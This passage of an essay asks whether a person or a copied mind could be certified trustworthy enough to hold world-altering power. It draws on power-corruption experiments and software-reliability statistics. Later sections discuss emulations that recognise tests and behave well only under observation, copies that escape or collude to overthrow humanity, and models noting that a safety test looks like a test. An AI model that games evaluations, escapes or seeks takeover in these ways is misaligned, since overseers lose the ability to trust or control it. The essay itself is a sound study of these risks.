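| Bendahan and colleagues | 39% | 61% | 59% | 78% |
| Giurge and colleagues | 24% | 26% | 53% | 47% |

Only half of the original result held up. In both experiments leaders were more selfish when they had the extra option, but having more followers made a difference only in the first. The extra option was also three times as lucrative as the other selfish one, so the money alone may explain its effect. In the second experiment, Giurge and colleagues left out 14 leaders whose sessions were so small that they might have guessed who their followers were. With these leaders included, the effect of the extra option was no longer statistically significant. Giurge and colleagues suggest that leaders who can identify their followers may behave better. If so, even this slight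 loss of anonymity restrained people, as we would expect from the third premise.

The second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues tested whether honesty protects people, which neither of these experiments did. It used data from 240 students who had filled in a HEXACO personality questionnaire, including its honesty scale, several weeks earlier. On the day of the experiment, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. About 81 percent chose the default split, 16 percent the generous one, and only 3 percent the selfish one. The researchers announced these results to everyone before the game began.

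The researchers then made 168 of the students leaders for three stages of five rounds each. All started with one follower and three options, and 96 of them kept this arrangement throughout. The other 72, chosen at random, got two more followers in the second stage and the very selfish option in the third. In that stage, they could gain an extra three dollars a round by taking the very selfish option, or one dollar by taking the milder one.

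Most of the leaders with extra power took the selfish option after saying that a responsible leader should not. Among leaders who had rejected that option beforehand, 13 of the 67 with extra power (19 percent) never took it in the last two stages, compared with 44 of the 94 whose power stayed the same (47 percent). The estimated chance that a leader with extra power would be selfish in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 percent in the first stage to 25 percent in the second and 39 percent in the third. For the other leaders it stayed at about 14 percent.

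Students with higher honesty scores made fewer selfish choices at the start (a standardised coefficient of −0.33). Bendahan and colleagues had also predicted that power would corrupt honest leaders less, but they found no sign of this. Extra power seems to have made honest leaders more selfish about as quickly as it did other leaders. Power increased selfishness most in leaders with high levels of testosterone in their saliva.

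Despite these results, honesty is still useful to a selector, since the honest leaders were the better choice at the outset. The researchers could also easily have missed a moderate protective effect, because the high-power group had only 72 leaders. *Situational affordances for prosocial behaviour* used economic games and two large studies of daily life to test whether Honesty-Humility predicts decent behaviour more strongly when people have power over others, and found inconsistent evidence.

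Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured moral identity, which is how much being fair, caring, generous and so on matters to someone's sense of self. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* describes their laboratory experiment, in which 102 undergraduates wrote an essay, some about a time they had felt powerful and others about an ordinary day. Each then took between zero and ten points from a pool of 500 that they believed they were sharing with others. Taking more points improved a person's chance of winning $100, but if people took too many, nobody could win.

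Participants who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, people with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and people with a strong one took about 5.5. A survey of 173 working adults showed a similar pattern. Assertive people were more likely than passive ones to say they had cheated their employer in the past week if their moral identity was weak, and less likely if it was strong. DeCelles and colleagues think that feeling powerful makes people with a strong moral identity more aware of the moral side of a decision, and other people less aware of it.

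If DeCelles and colleagues are right, a selector who found someone with a strong enough moral identity could expect power to improve that person's behavior. But their laboratory participants only wrote about having had power, and Giurge and colleagues object that such essays reveal what the researchers expect. Participants who took fewer points may also have been acting prudently, since emptying the pool would have lost them the prize too. Bendahan and colleagues cite this work among their reasons for predicting that honesty would protect leaders from corruption, but it didn't when they gave participants real power and real money. Their experiment is probably the better guide, although honesty and moral identity are different traits, and none of these studies gave real power to people whose moral identity had been measured.

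The experiments involved students and fairly small sums, and the survey of working adults relied on their own admissions of cheating their employers. We can't infer from these studies how someone would govern the world. But the third premise requires only that conduct under supervision is an unsafe guide to conduct without it, not that power corrupts good people. Two careful teams disagree about whether power makes good people better or worse, which is reason enough to accept the weaker claim.

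### Two hundred temptations

The last premise rests on arithmetic and would hold even if supervision made no difference. If a failure would kill everyone alive, a 1 percent chance of it means 80 million expected deaths, so a limit of 1 percent is already generous. The copy might face many temptations, since it could live for thousands of years of its own time. Suppose it faces 10,000. To have a 99 percent chance of resisting them all, it can have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of giving in to each.

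Observers can only count. If a person gives in to each temptation with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of resisting *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

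*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under this rule, known as the rule of three, if someone has resisted 200 serious temptations, about one every nine weeks for 35 years, the upper bound on their chance of giving in to each one is 3/200, or 1.5 percent. That is about 15,000 times higher than the one in a million that the post requires. To lower the bound that far, a selector would have to watch the candidate resist about three million temptations, which would take more than 8,000 years at one a day.

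The bound doesn't mean that the candidate will give in 1.5 percent of the time. The true rate could be far lower, or zero. What a selector really wants to know is how likely this person is to resist the next 10,000, and for that she needs a prior, a statement of what she believed before seeing the record. One way to express complete ignorance is a uniform prior, which treats every resistance rate *q* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of resisting *n* temptations in a row is then the average of *q*^*n* over that range, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of resisting *n* and then *m* more is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives

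P(resists the next *m*, after resisting *n*) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

A person who has resisted all 200 temptations so far has a 201/202 chance, or 99.5 percent, of resisting the next one. Their chance of resisting all of the next 10,000 is 201/10,201, or about 2 percent. An employer who reviews staff every year cares mostly about the first figure, but someone granting power they cannot take back needs the second.

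Littlewood and Strigini found the same difficulty with software. They apply this formula to a method that has worked in all *n* of its applications, which gives it a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of working next time. A selection process that had chosen ten trustworthy holders out of ten would still have a 1 in 12 chance of failing with the eleventh. With a similar prior, a machine that has run continuously for some time without failing has an even chance of running for that long again without failing.

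A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. By their formula, an engineer with no prior belief about a system would have to run it without failure for a billion hours, over 100,000 years, to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting another billion. Their paper is about software, but the limit applies to people as well, because it comes from how little evidence a run of successes contains.

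The uniform prior implies that an unknown candidate will give in half the time, which greatly underrates decent people. Suppose instead that, before looking at the record, the selector expects a failure rate of one in 10,000 and considers lower rates somewhat more likely than higher ones (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9,999). She would then give the candidate a 50.0 percent chance of resisting 10,000 temptations. After 200 successes, this rises to 50.5 percent, so nearly all her confidence comes from what she believed before she saw the record. In a similar example, Littlewood and Strigini show that an engineer who tests a program for 1,000 hours can end up believing that its median life is a million hours only if he more or less believed it before the test.

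Engineers sometimes have good grounds for such a belief, like a simple design, a proven theory, or a long line of nearly identical machines. A selector's grounds would be that the candidate is trustworthy, which is what the certificate was supposed to establish.

### If some people never betray

Both calculations assume that everyone has some rate of betrayal, as a machine part has a failure rate. Many people would reject this assumption. It seems at least as natural to think that some people would never betray their friends, however often they were asked.

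Suppose, then, that half of the candidates never betray a trust and the other half give in to 1 percent of temptations. Someone from the second group has a 0.99^200 chance of resisting 200 in a row, which is about 13 percent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate with this record belongs to the first group is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.134) = 0.88.

The chance of resisting the next 10,000 is also about 88 percent, because anyone in the second group would almost certainly give in at least once. With the uniform prior, the chance given the same record was 2 percent.

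The record can't settle which model is right, but the idea that some people never fail is more than wishful thinking. Littlewood and Strigini accept a similar idea for software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisits their earlier paper. They argue that much of what programmers do to avoid and remove bugs is evidence that a program may have no faults at all, rather than evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. They call the probability that a program has no faults its probability of perfection.

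The experiment by Bendahan and colleagues also suggests that people differ considerably in how readily they act selfishly. In the last two stages, 13 of the 67 leaders with extra power were never selfish in ten rounds, while 35 were selfish in at least half of them. If all 67 had been equally likely to be selfish in each round, the 13 who never were would imply a rate of about 15 percent a round, and hardly anyone would have been selfish in at least half the rounds. Still, turning down ten chances to make a few dollars doesn't show that someone will turn down every chance.

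The 88 percent depends on both of the numbers that went into it. This table changes each of them:

| How the other candidates fail | Chance that the person never betrays, if half of all candidates never do | The same, if one in 20 never do |
|---|---|---|
| They give in to 1 temptation in 100 | 88% | 28% |
| They give in to 1 temptation in 1,000 | 55% | 6% |
| They give in only in conditions nobody has tested | 50% | 5% |

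In the bottom row, both kinds of people would be certain to produce 200 successes, so the record can't help the selector tell them apart. The probability stays at 50 percent however long the record of successes gets.

The most troubling case is a familiar sort of person, one who is honest only while it serves him. Someone who is honest because he expects to be caught will resist every temptation until he no longer expects it. Someone ambitious will pass up a small theft that could lose him a great prize. The first would fail when unsupervised and the second when the gain is enormous, and both conditions define a position of extreme trust.

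Engineers' standard answer to untested conditions is to test under worse ones. They load a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry, and if it holds, they can trust it with ordinary traffic. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this works only where engineers can identify the stress and more of it makes failure steadily more likely. Software often fails because of an unusual combination of events instead. People may well fail the same way, since a man could refuse every bribe for thirty years and then give in to a threat against his son. Examiners also can't offer a candidate more power than the post itself carries, so every test would involve far less power than the job. Copies of a person could take far more tests than the person could, but more tests of the wrong kind would still leave a selector in the bottom row.

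### Decades of conduct

Many people would object that this arithmetic misses how we come to know anyone, since nobody counts a friend's temptations. Over thirty or forty years, we see how she treats people who can do nothing for her, and how she acts when she is frightened, ill or passed over for promotion. If a woman has returned $80,000 that her bank paid her by mistake, nursed a difficult mother for six years, and lost a good job for refusing to sign a false safety report, it seems almost insulting to say that she might turn out to be a tyrant.

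This objection has a lot of merit. A varied life tests a person under more conditions than a long series of similar temptations does, so it leaves fewer conditions under which bad character could go undetected. Some of her choices also involved large sacrifices, and nobody would have noticed if she had chosen differently. A person who was honest only for fear of being caught would have kept the money if the bank seemed unlikely to notice. If a selector had to choose somebody, evidence like this should probably count for more than any questionnaire.

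But occasions like these are few. If she has met five and done the right thing each time, the upper bound on her failure rate is 45 percent (by the exact formula, since the rule of three is too rough for such small numbers). She also met all five as an ordinary person, among others with about as much power as she had. She refused to sign for an employer who could sack her, but nobody has seen how she acts with power over employees, still less over a population that couldn't remove her. Aldrich Ames also had a long record, with more than twenty years at the CIA, when he began to sell its secrets.

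Her record is also short compared with the time she would experience in the post. A copy running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through another fifty years in about 18 days. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for continuous operation, which again assumes no prior belief, gives a person with fifty good years an even chance of another fifty and a 1 percent chance of another 4,000. Anyone who knows her will think these odds far too low, and may be right, but that confidence would come from a belief about her character that nobody has tested by watching a person for 4,000 years.

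Forty years of good conduct are still an excellent basis for trusting her in ordinary life, including as a judge or the guardian of a child. The situations she would face in those posts would be fairly similar to those she has already faced, and a court or a relative could step in if they weren't.

### Beating the alternatives

Perhaps certification is the wrong standard. Parents choose babysitters and voters choose presidents without proof that the chance of failure is below one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about robotic surgery. Human surgeons make many mistakes, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients even if nobody could certify it to aircraft standards. A selector choosing whom to copy might likewise argue that the candidate only has to be better than the other options. If someone is going to build a powerful AI anyway, a carefully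 chosen human mind could be much safer than a random one or an AI with arbitrary goals, which is roughly Salamon's case for emulation.

This is the best reply to the argument, and it defeats the conclusion that selection is pointless. Comparing candidates takes much weaker evidence than certifying one. The selector needs only some reason to think that people who score well on her tests, or who have lived well, are less likely to abuse power than people who haven't. She doesn't need to know the failure rate in the post. The best-of-10,000 calculation suggests that even weak tests could reduce the risk a good deal, provided that the dangerous candidates don't fake their way to the top of the ranking. If she has to choose someone, she should choose as carefully as she can.

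The result of a comparison depends heavily on which alternatives it includes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying the chosen candidate carries a 10 percent risk of disaster, copying a random adult 25 percent, and building an AI from scratch 50 percent. Copying the candidate is clearly the best of the three. If postponing everything for ten years carries a 3 percent risk, copying her is no longer the best option, though nothing about her has changed. Sharing the power among many people, or keeping a way to switch the copy off, could also be safer. The people most eager to go ahead will often be the ones who describe the alternatives, and they have an obvious motive to say that waiting is impossible. A fixed limit of 1 percent would rule out copying her regardless of which alternatives were considered.

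Regulators sometimes approve things that they can't show to be safe enough. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, one of the first airliners that depended on software to fly, even though the authority's head of avionics, quoted in *Design for validation*, admitted that it could not fully verify that software. The decision was defensible, but if a fault had appeared in one aircraft, the authority could have grounded the others while engineers corrected it.

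Littlewood and Strigini recommended in 2011 that people be open about how they decide what to do when nobody can show that a system meets its requirement. The options are to do without the system, to use it with limited confidence, or to relax the requirement, at least early in the system's life. They regard relaxing the requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which experts should not disguise by stretching the technical evidence. The risk from a copied mind would fall on everybody, so a favorable comparison with the other finalists would be a poor justification to people who had never agreed to the selection process.

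The two standards also lead to different arrangements after selection. The people who appointed someone could reasonably stop watching her if she had been certified, but if she was only the best candidate available, they should watch her as closely as they can and preferably change the post so that it doesn't need someone so reliable. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry took this approach to software. Assessors were never to assume that a safety-critical program would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have a separate safety system too. The two-person rule similarly reduces how much depends on any one member of a missile crew.

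## Testing a copied mind before it is given power

If brain emulation worked, examiners could test a copied mind with three million serious temptations, which would be impossible with a living person. They could restart the copy after each one with no memory of the last. They would be examining the mind that was going to hold the power, rather than guessing at its conduct from the life of the person it was copied from. In principle, this answers much of the case against certification.

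### Whom to copy

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the record of a meeting of about thirty researchers, calls emulation a possible source of software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". That is a low standard, because tyrants have human brains too. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, summarises an earlier workshop at which Randal Koene, founder of the emulation foundation Carboncopies, warned that a single bad actor might become an emulation and then rule everyone else like a god.

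In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) contrasts copies of people "selected for their stability, loyalties, and ethics" with cruder emulations that might come first and resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs. Loyalty is the riskiest of these qualities to select for because it can lead an officer to carry out a criminal order.

Advocates of emulation disagree about how much selection could achieve. The more optimistic ones would start with more than ten people, chosen for philosophical competence so that no early mistake about what is worth wanting becomes permanent. The group would not need perfect values, because its task would be to stop AI from killing everyone, and it could leave the hardest moral questions for later. If a few members turned out to be cruel, the others could restrain them together, as people do now.

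Critics of this plan think careful selection might be acceptable, but they would rather pause AI development for decades and first work out how to settle philosophical questions. They fear that power would corrupt even well-chosen people, who might control the resources of whole stars. They also expect the public to object to an unrepresentative group. Philosophical competence tends to go with atheism, for example, so people picked for it would be quite unlike humanity as a whole. Finally, the first people copied would decide whether to copy anybody else. This seems the most serious problem, because a group can restrain its bad members only while nobody in it is much stronger than the rest, and the first people copied would have ample opportunity to become stronger.

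At the 2019 workshop, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether a small group of sages or everyone together should oversee the world's AI. He preferred the second option, and observed that the corporate and military leaders who control AI today are already a small group, but nobody selected them for wisdom. Wiley doubts that the public would do better, since crowds can turn into mobs and a majority can oppress minorities.

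Nobody can map a brain without slicing it up, so the selectors' first candidates will be people who are already dead, dying, or willing to die for an uncertain result. People in the last group probably have an unusual tolerance for risk, which is a poor quality in someone about to make irreversible decisions for others. Selectors could turn to the preserved brains of people who died earlier. But without recordings from the living brain, researchers would have to infer how its neurons behaved from their structure alone, which leaves much undetermined.

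### What examiners could do with a copy

In her talk, Salamon suggested that examiners could repeatedly test a copied mind from the same starting point and then place it in a carefully chosen role, which could make its behaviour far more predictable than any employee's. She compared this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know when a guard is watching.

If a copied mind has no memory of earlier tests, examiners can run an experiment on it that psychologists can't run on living people. Suppose they offer the copy $10 million for a secret file while its supervisor is in the next room, and it refuses. They then restart it and make the same offer while the supervisor is abroad. If it accepts, the supervisor's presence made the difference. A living person would remember the first offer and might guess the purpose of the second. Repeating the experiment in many situations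 would show directly how far someone's good conduct depends on being watched, which no record of a supervised career can show.

Examiners could also put every candidate through identical situations, including the rejected ones, whom commanders and adjudicators never observe in the job. A researcher could give 500 candidates an integrity test, put all 500 in simulated command, and correlate their scores with what they did. In practice there might be five candidates, because nobody will scan hundreds of brains just to compare applicants. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take some 16,000 microscopes, with components costing one to two billion dollars. These estimates are rough, and the paper's author made them partly with the help of an AI model.

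Examiners can also simulate the power itself. The students in the Swiss experiments controlled only a few dollars, but a copy could believe for a month that it controlled an army, a currency and every other AI, and that nobody could stop it. Examiners could even give the copy more power than the real post carries, as engineers do when they overload a bridge to test it.

### Three million clean runs

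Suppose the examiners start the copy three million times from one saved state. Each run simulates a different day with one serious temptation, and the copy resists every time. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its chance of giving in to a temptation is one in a million. That meets the standard for a post with 10,000 temptations, which a living candidate could not meet with 35 years of good conduct.

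The runs add up to about 8,200 years of experience. A thousand copies running a thousand times faster than a brain would finish them in three days, but near-future hardware would be much slower. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, one copy at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a common AI chip, and the world will have the equivalent of about 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. At 20,000 chips per copy, all the chips could run 5,000 copies and finish the tests in 600 days. One percent of the chips would take 164 years.

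The situations have to differ in ways that could change the copy's choice. A computer program with no random element does the same thing whenever it starts from the same state with the same input, so three million identical runs would give the examiners no more information than one. Small variations add little. The examiners might write 300 basic situations and make 10,000 versions of each by changing names, places and sums of money. If the copy's choice depends almost entirely on the basic situation, they have about 300 independent observations, and the upper bound is 1 percent instead of one in a million.

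The bound also covers only the kinds of situation that somebody thought to simulate. Suppose ten of the 10,000 temptations in the post are of a kind that nobody imagined, and the copy has a 10 percent chance of giving in to each. Its chance of getting through all ten is 0.9^10, or 35 percent, and the three million clean runs don't raise it. New temptations are likely because the holder of this post would change the world. An examiner in 1900 could have tested an official with bribes and threats, but would probably not have thought of a forged video call from the official's daughter.

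Examiners could search for the copy's weak points instead of testing it at random. They could offer a bribe, notice what made the copy hesitate, restart it, and make a more tempting offer. A determined search that found nothing would be much better evidence of trustworthiness than the same number of random tests. Examiners should also test copies in groups. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds Emma, an emulation combining thousands of people's brain scans. The company first tests her alone, then puts many copies of her together with apparent chances to collude and overthrow humanity, because a group may be dangerous even if its members are not.

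### A candidate who remembers volunteering

Emma's makers often let her believe that she has escaped into the real world, then watch whether she copies herself or tries to exterminate her enemies. The test works only if she believes she has escaped. Bradley and Saad point out that an emulation that knew it was in a secure facility could behave well just to get out. AI developers already have this problem, since some language models have written during safety tests that the situation looked like a test.

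Someone chosen for copying would have more reason than Emma to be suspicious, because she would remember volunteering. She would know that her examiners planned three million simulated runs and one real appointment. Unless she had evidence of which one she was in, she should put the chance that her power was real at one in 3,000,001. The examiners couldn't start from a state before she had heard of the project, because the scan records her brain as it was at her death. They could remove the memory, but they would then be testing a different mind from the one they had selected. If they also gave the power to the edited version, it would wake up in charge of the world without knowing how that had happened.

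The danger is greatest if the worst candidates are the best at recognising a simulation. Suppose ten candidates out of 10,000 would abuse real power but always recognise the tests and behave perfectly in them. If one in 100 of the other candidates also behaves perfectly, about 100 of them pass with the ten, and a randomly chosen finalist has a 9 percent chance of being dangerous. If harder tests let only one in 1,000 of the others pass, the chance rises to 50 percent. The added difficulty removes honest but imperfect people and none of the ten, much as faking can make the highest scores on a questionnaire less reliable.

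A copy might also be more likely to stay honest if it suspected that it was still being tested. Bradley and Saad suggest that Emma's makers could leave her slightly unsure, even after her release, whether she was still in training, so that bad behaviour would always seem risky. This is the same idea as the Panopticon, and it would probably work for a while. But a mind that thought a thousand times faster than its makers would have a long time to look for flaws in a simulation, and might eventually become fairly sure that it wasn't in one.

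Examiners would have a great advantage over a polygraph operator because they could record the activity of every simulated neuron. They could tell some copies that they were in a test, tell others nothing, and learn how this brain looks when it thinks it is being tested. They could then discard the runs in which the copy seemed to suspect a test. This may be the best way around the problem, but the remaining runs would be those in which the copy had noticed least, and the holder of the real post would have years to notice more.

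### A thousand years in the post

Day-long runs from one saved state measure the person as she was on the first day, so they can miss later changes in her values. Most adults can name something they cared about ten years ago and no longer do. They usually approve of the change, but this is weak reassurance because they are judging it by their new values.

Suppose a copy's values at the end of each decade correlate at 0.95 (an invented figure) with its values at the start, and the changes are otherwise random. After a century, their correlation with the values the examiners tested is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. After a thousand years, which a copy running at a thousand times human speed would live through in one calendar year, it is less than 0.01. People may have a core of character that never drifts, in which case the correlation would level off above zero, but human lives are too short to test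 this.

The examiners could let some copies live through a thousand simulated years, but each run would give them only one observation. If 20 copies behaved well throughout, the upper bound on the chance of the mind going bad in that time would still be 14 percent. The simulated world would also have to stay convincing for the whole run. If it was duller or lonelier than the real post, the copies might change for reasons unrelated to power.

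Another way to limit change is to keep restarting the copy. Salamon mentioned that an emulated person could save herself when she was most productive and reboot when she began to feel differently, and that "Big Brother" could do the same to keep people's goals as he wanted them. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company often restores Emma to an earlier state, partly because her work gets much worse after about a hundred years without a reset. A copy reset every year would never drift far, but it would forget everything it had learned that year unless it left itself notes.

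Somebody would have to decide when to reset the copy. If the copy decides, a corrupted copy can refuse, and if another person decides, the selectors have to vet that person too.

### Errors in copying and later edits

An emulation could also differ from the original on its first day. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* distinguishes how a neuron responds to signals within milliseconds, which scientists understand fairly well, from how connections strengthen and weaken over hours and days. The slow changes are much harder to study because imaging at the necessary resolution destroys the tissue, so researchers can image each connection only once. Small errors in modelling these changes could matter a good deal, since antidepressants alter how people process emotions and a difference of one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how they think. An emulation with slightly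 wrong learning rules might therefore be recognisably the same person but with altered learning, emotional control and personality, like someone after long use of a drug.

Testing the copy directly can catch some copying errors, because the tests examine whatever the copying produced. The original could also take some of the tests while she was alive, so that examiners could compare her answers with the copy's. But faulty rules for learning would do their damage slowly, and a day-long run would miss most of it. Many emulation models avoid this problem by leaving out long-term learning. A copy built that way could hardly drift, but, like a patient who cannot form new memories, it would be unable to govern.

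*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion among the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and other researchers, contains a more hopeful argument. People know roughly how human minds go wrong, so they would recognise the signs in a copy. Researchers could also check whether the copy's responses had the same causes as they would in a living brain. The argument is reasonable for a breakdown or a delusion, which any psychiatrist would notice, but a slight loss of guilt or fear might look like confidence in someone newly appointed to high office.

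By late 2026 nobody had emulated any animal well enough to measure such errors. The most advanced model of a whole animal was a simulated roundworm, *C. elegans*, that moved like a worm but could not learn and did not copy any particular worm. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that no one had recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best results were about 80 percent of the brain in young zebrafish and about half of the neurons in *C. elegans*, which has only 302. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show individual connections was about one cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Their report does not address whether an emulation would keep the original's personality, which a selector would most need to know. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presents a complete map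 of a male fruit fly's brain, and The Decoder reports that Eon Systems wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, amid doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

Even a perfect copy might change later. Salamon warned that emulated brains could quickly become inhuman once people started editing them. At the 2019 workshop, Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two organisations concerned with AI risk, asked what would happen if giving up part of an emulation's humanity brought it an advantage elsewhere. A project that edited its copies could then overtake one that refused. Every edit also casts doubt on the earlier tests, so a copy that improved its own memory once a week would need another three million runs every week.

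The examiners themselves would be tempted to edit the mind. Emma's makers respond to each bad choice by erasing her memory, adjusting her brain and testing her again. A mind adjusted until it passes may have become trustworthy, or it may have lost only the reactions that the tests can detect. Selecting among existing people has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because nobody shaped their characters around the test.

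### One flaw in every copy

Copies of one person can't check one another the way different people can. Suppose each member of a council of eleven has a 10 percent chance of supporting a seizure of power. The chance that a majority supports it is about 0.03 percent if the members are different people who decide independently, but 10 percent if they are fresh copies of one person in the same situation, because they will all decide alike.

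Copies of one person would become less alike as their experiences differed, though nobody knows how quickly or whether their deepest faults would differ too. The obvious remedy for shared faults is to begin with several different people and form a council. But if the selectors used the same three million tests to choose every member, they would tend to choose people whose faults those tests had missed.

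Copying also lets an attacker use the examiners' methods. Someone who stole a copy could try one threat or argument after another, restarting the copy after each refusal, until one worked. He could then use it on the copy in power, which would have no memory of the earlier attempts. A living official, by contrast, can report a clumsy threat and be on guard against the next. Stealing a single file could therefore undo years of careful selection, and the attacker could exploit the same weakness in every running copy at once.

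### What the tests would do to the people tested

Salamon thought that moral objections might prevent this kind of testing. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which Emma's makers plausibly wrong her, and the tests described here would involve at least three of them. Her makers deceive her on an enormous scale, although most people regard much smaller lies as serious wrongs. They make her suffer social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive. They also delete copies of her, including early ones that are too confused to threaten anyone.

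All this assumes that emulations have experiences. In Bradley and Saad's story, the science of consciousness strongly suggests they do. If they don't, the tests hurt no one, but the examiners would have an obvious motive to believe that emulations have no experiences.

Emma's makers might plead self-defence, since an untested emulation could cause a catastrophe. Bradley and Saad reply that the company knowingly created the danger, and they compare the deletions to killing innocent scientists because of what their abilities might one day allow. Giving Emma a pleasant life afterwards may compensate the copy that lives it, but not the copies already deleted, just as a thief cannot repay his victim with a gift to a stranger. The company could also argue that less scrupulous rivals would win if it slowed down. This depends on whether those rivals exist, and a company in a hurry is a poor judge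 of that. Bradley and Saad would delay creating such minds until someone has solved these problems, though they do not claim that ethical testing is impossible.

A volunteer would be in a better position than Emma, who never agreed to anything. Before her death, the volunteer could consent to a stated programme of tests, including deception, as people sometimes do in psychology experiments. But those people can usually leave whenever they like and learn the truth at the end. A copy that believed its situation was real would not know there was a test to leave, and the examiners would delete it without telling it the truth. It would remember having consented, which surely matters, though how much must depend on the test. If one of the 300 basic situations is a threat to the candidate's child, 10,000 day-long versions of it add up to 27 years in which a parent believes her child is in danger.

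How bad it is to delete a copy may depend on how long it has lived. After one day, the copy has only a day of experience that the saved state lacks. Deleting it might be no worse for the person than losing a day to amnesia, and Bradley and Saad accept that people may survive some kinds of memory erasure. After twenty simulated years, the copy would have friends, plans and memories of its own, and deleting it would look much more like killing. But only the long runs could reveal gradual corruption.

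These objections affect the quality of the selection as well as its decency. A person who would be horrified to have thousands of copies of herself frightened and deleted will probably not volunteer, so the selectors would lose someone whose horror was a good sign. If she did volunteer, the version that received the power would find out what had happened to the others and might not forgive the people responsible. Examiners could, and perhaps should, leave out the cruellest tests, but then they would not know what the copy would do if someone threatened her child. Such a threat might well break a person who had refused every bribe.
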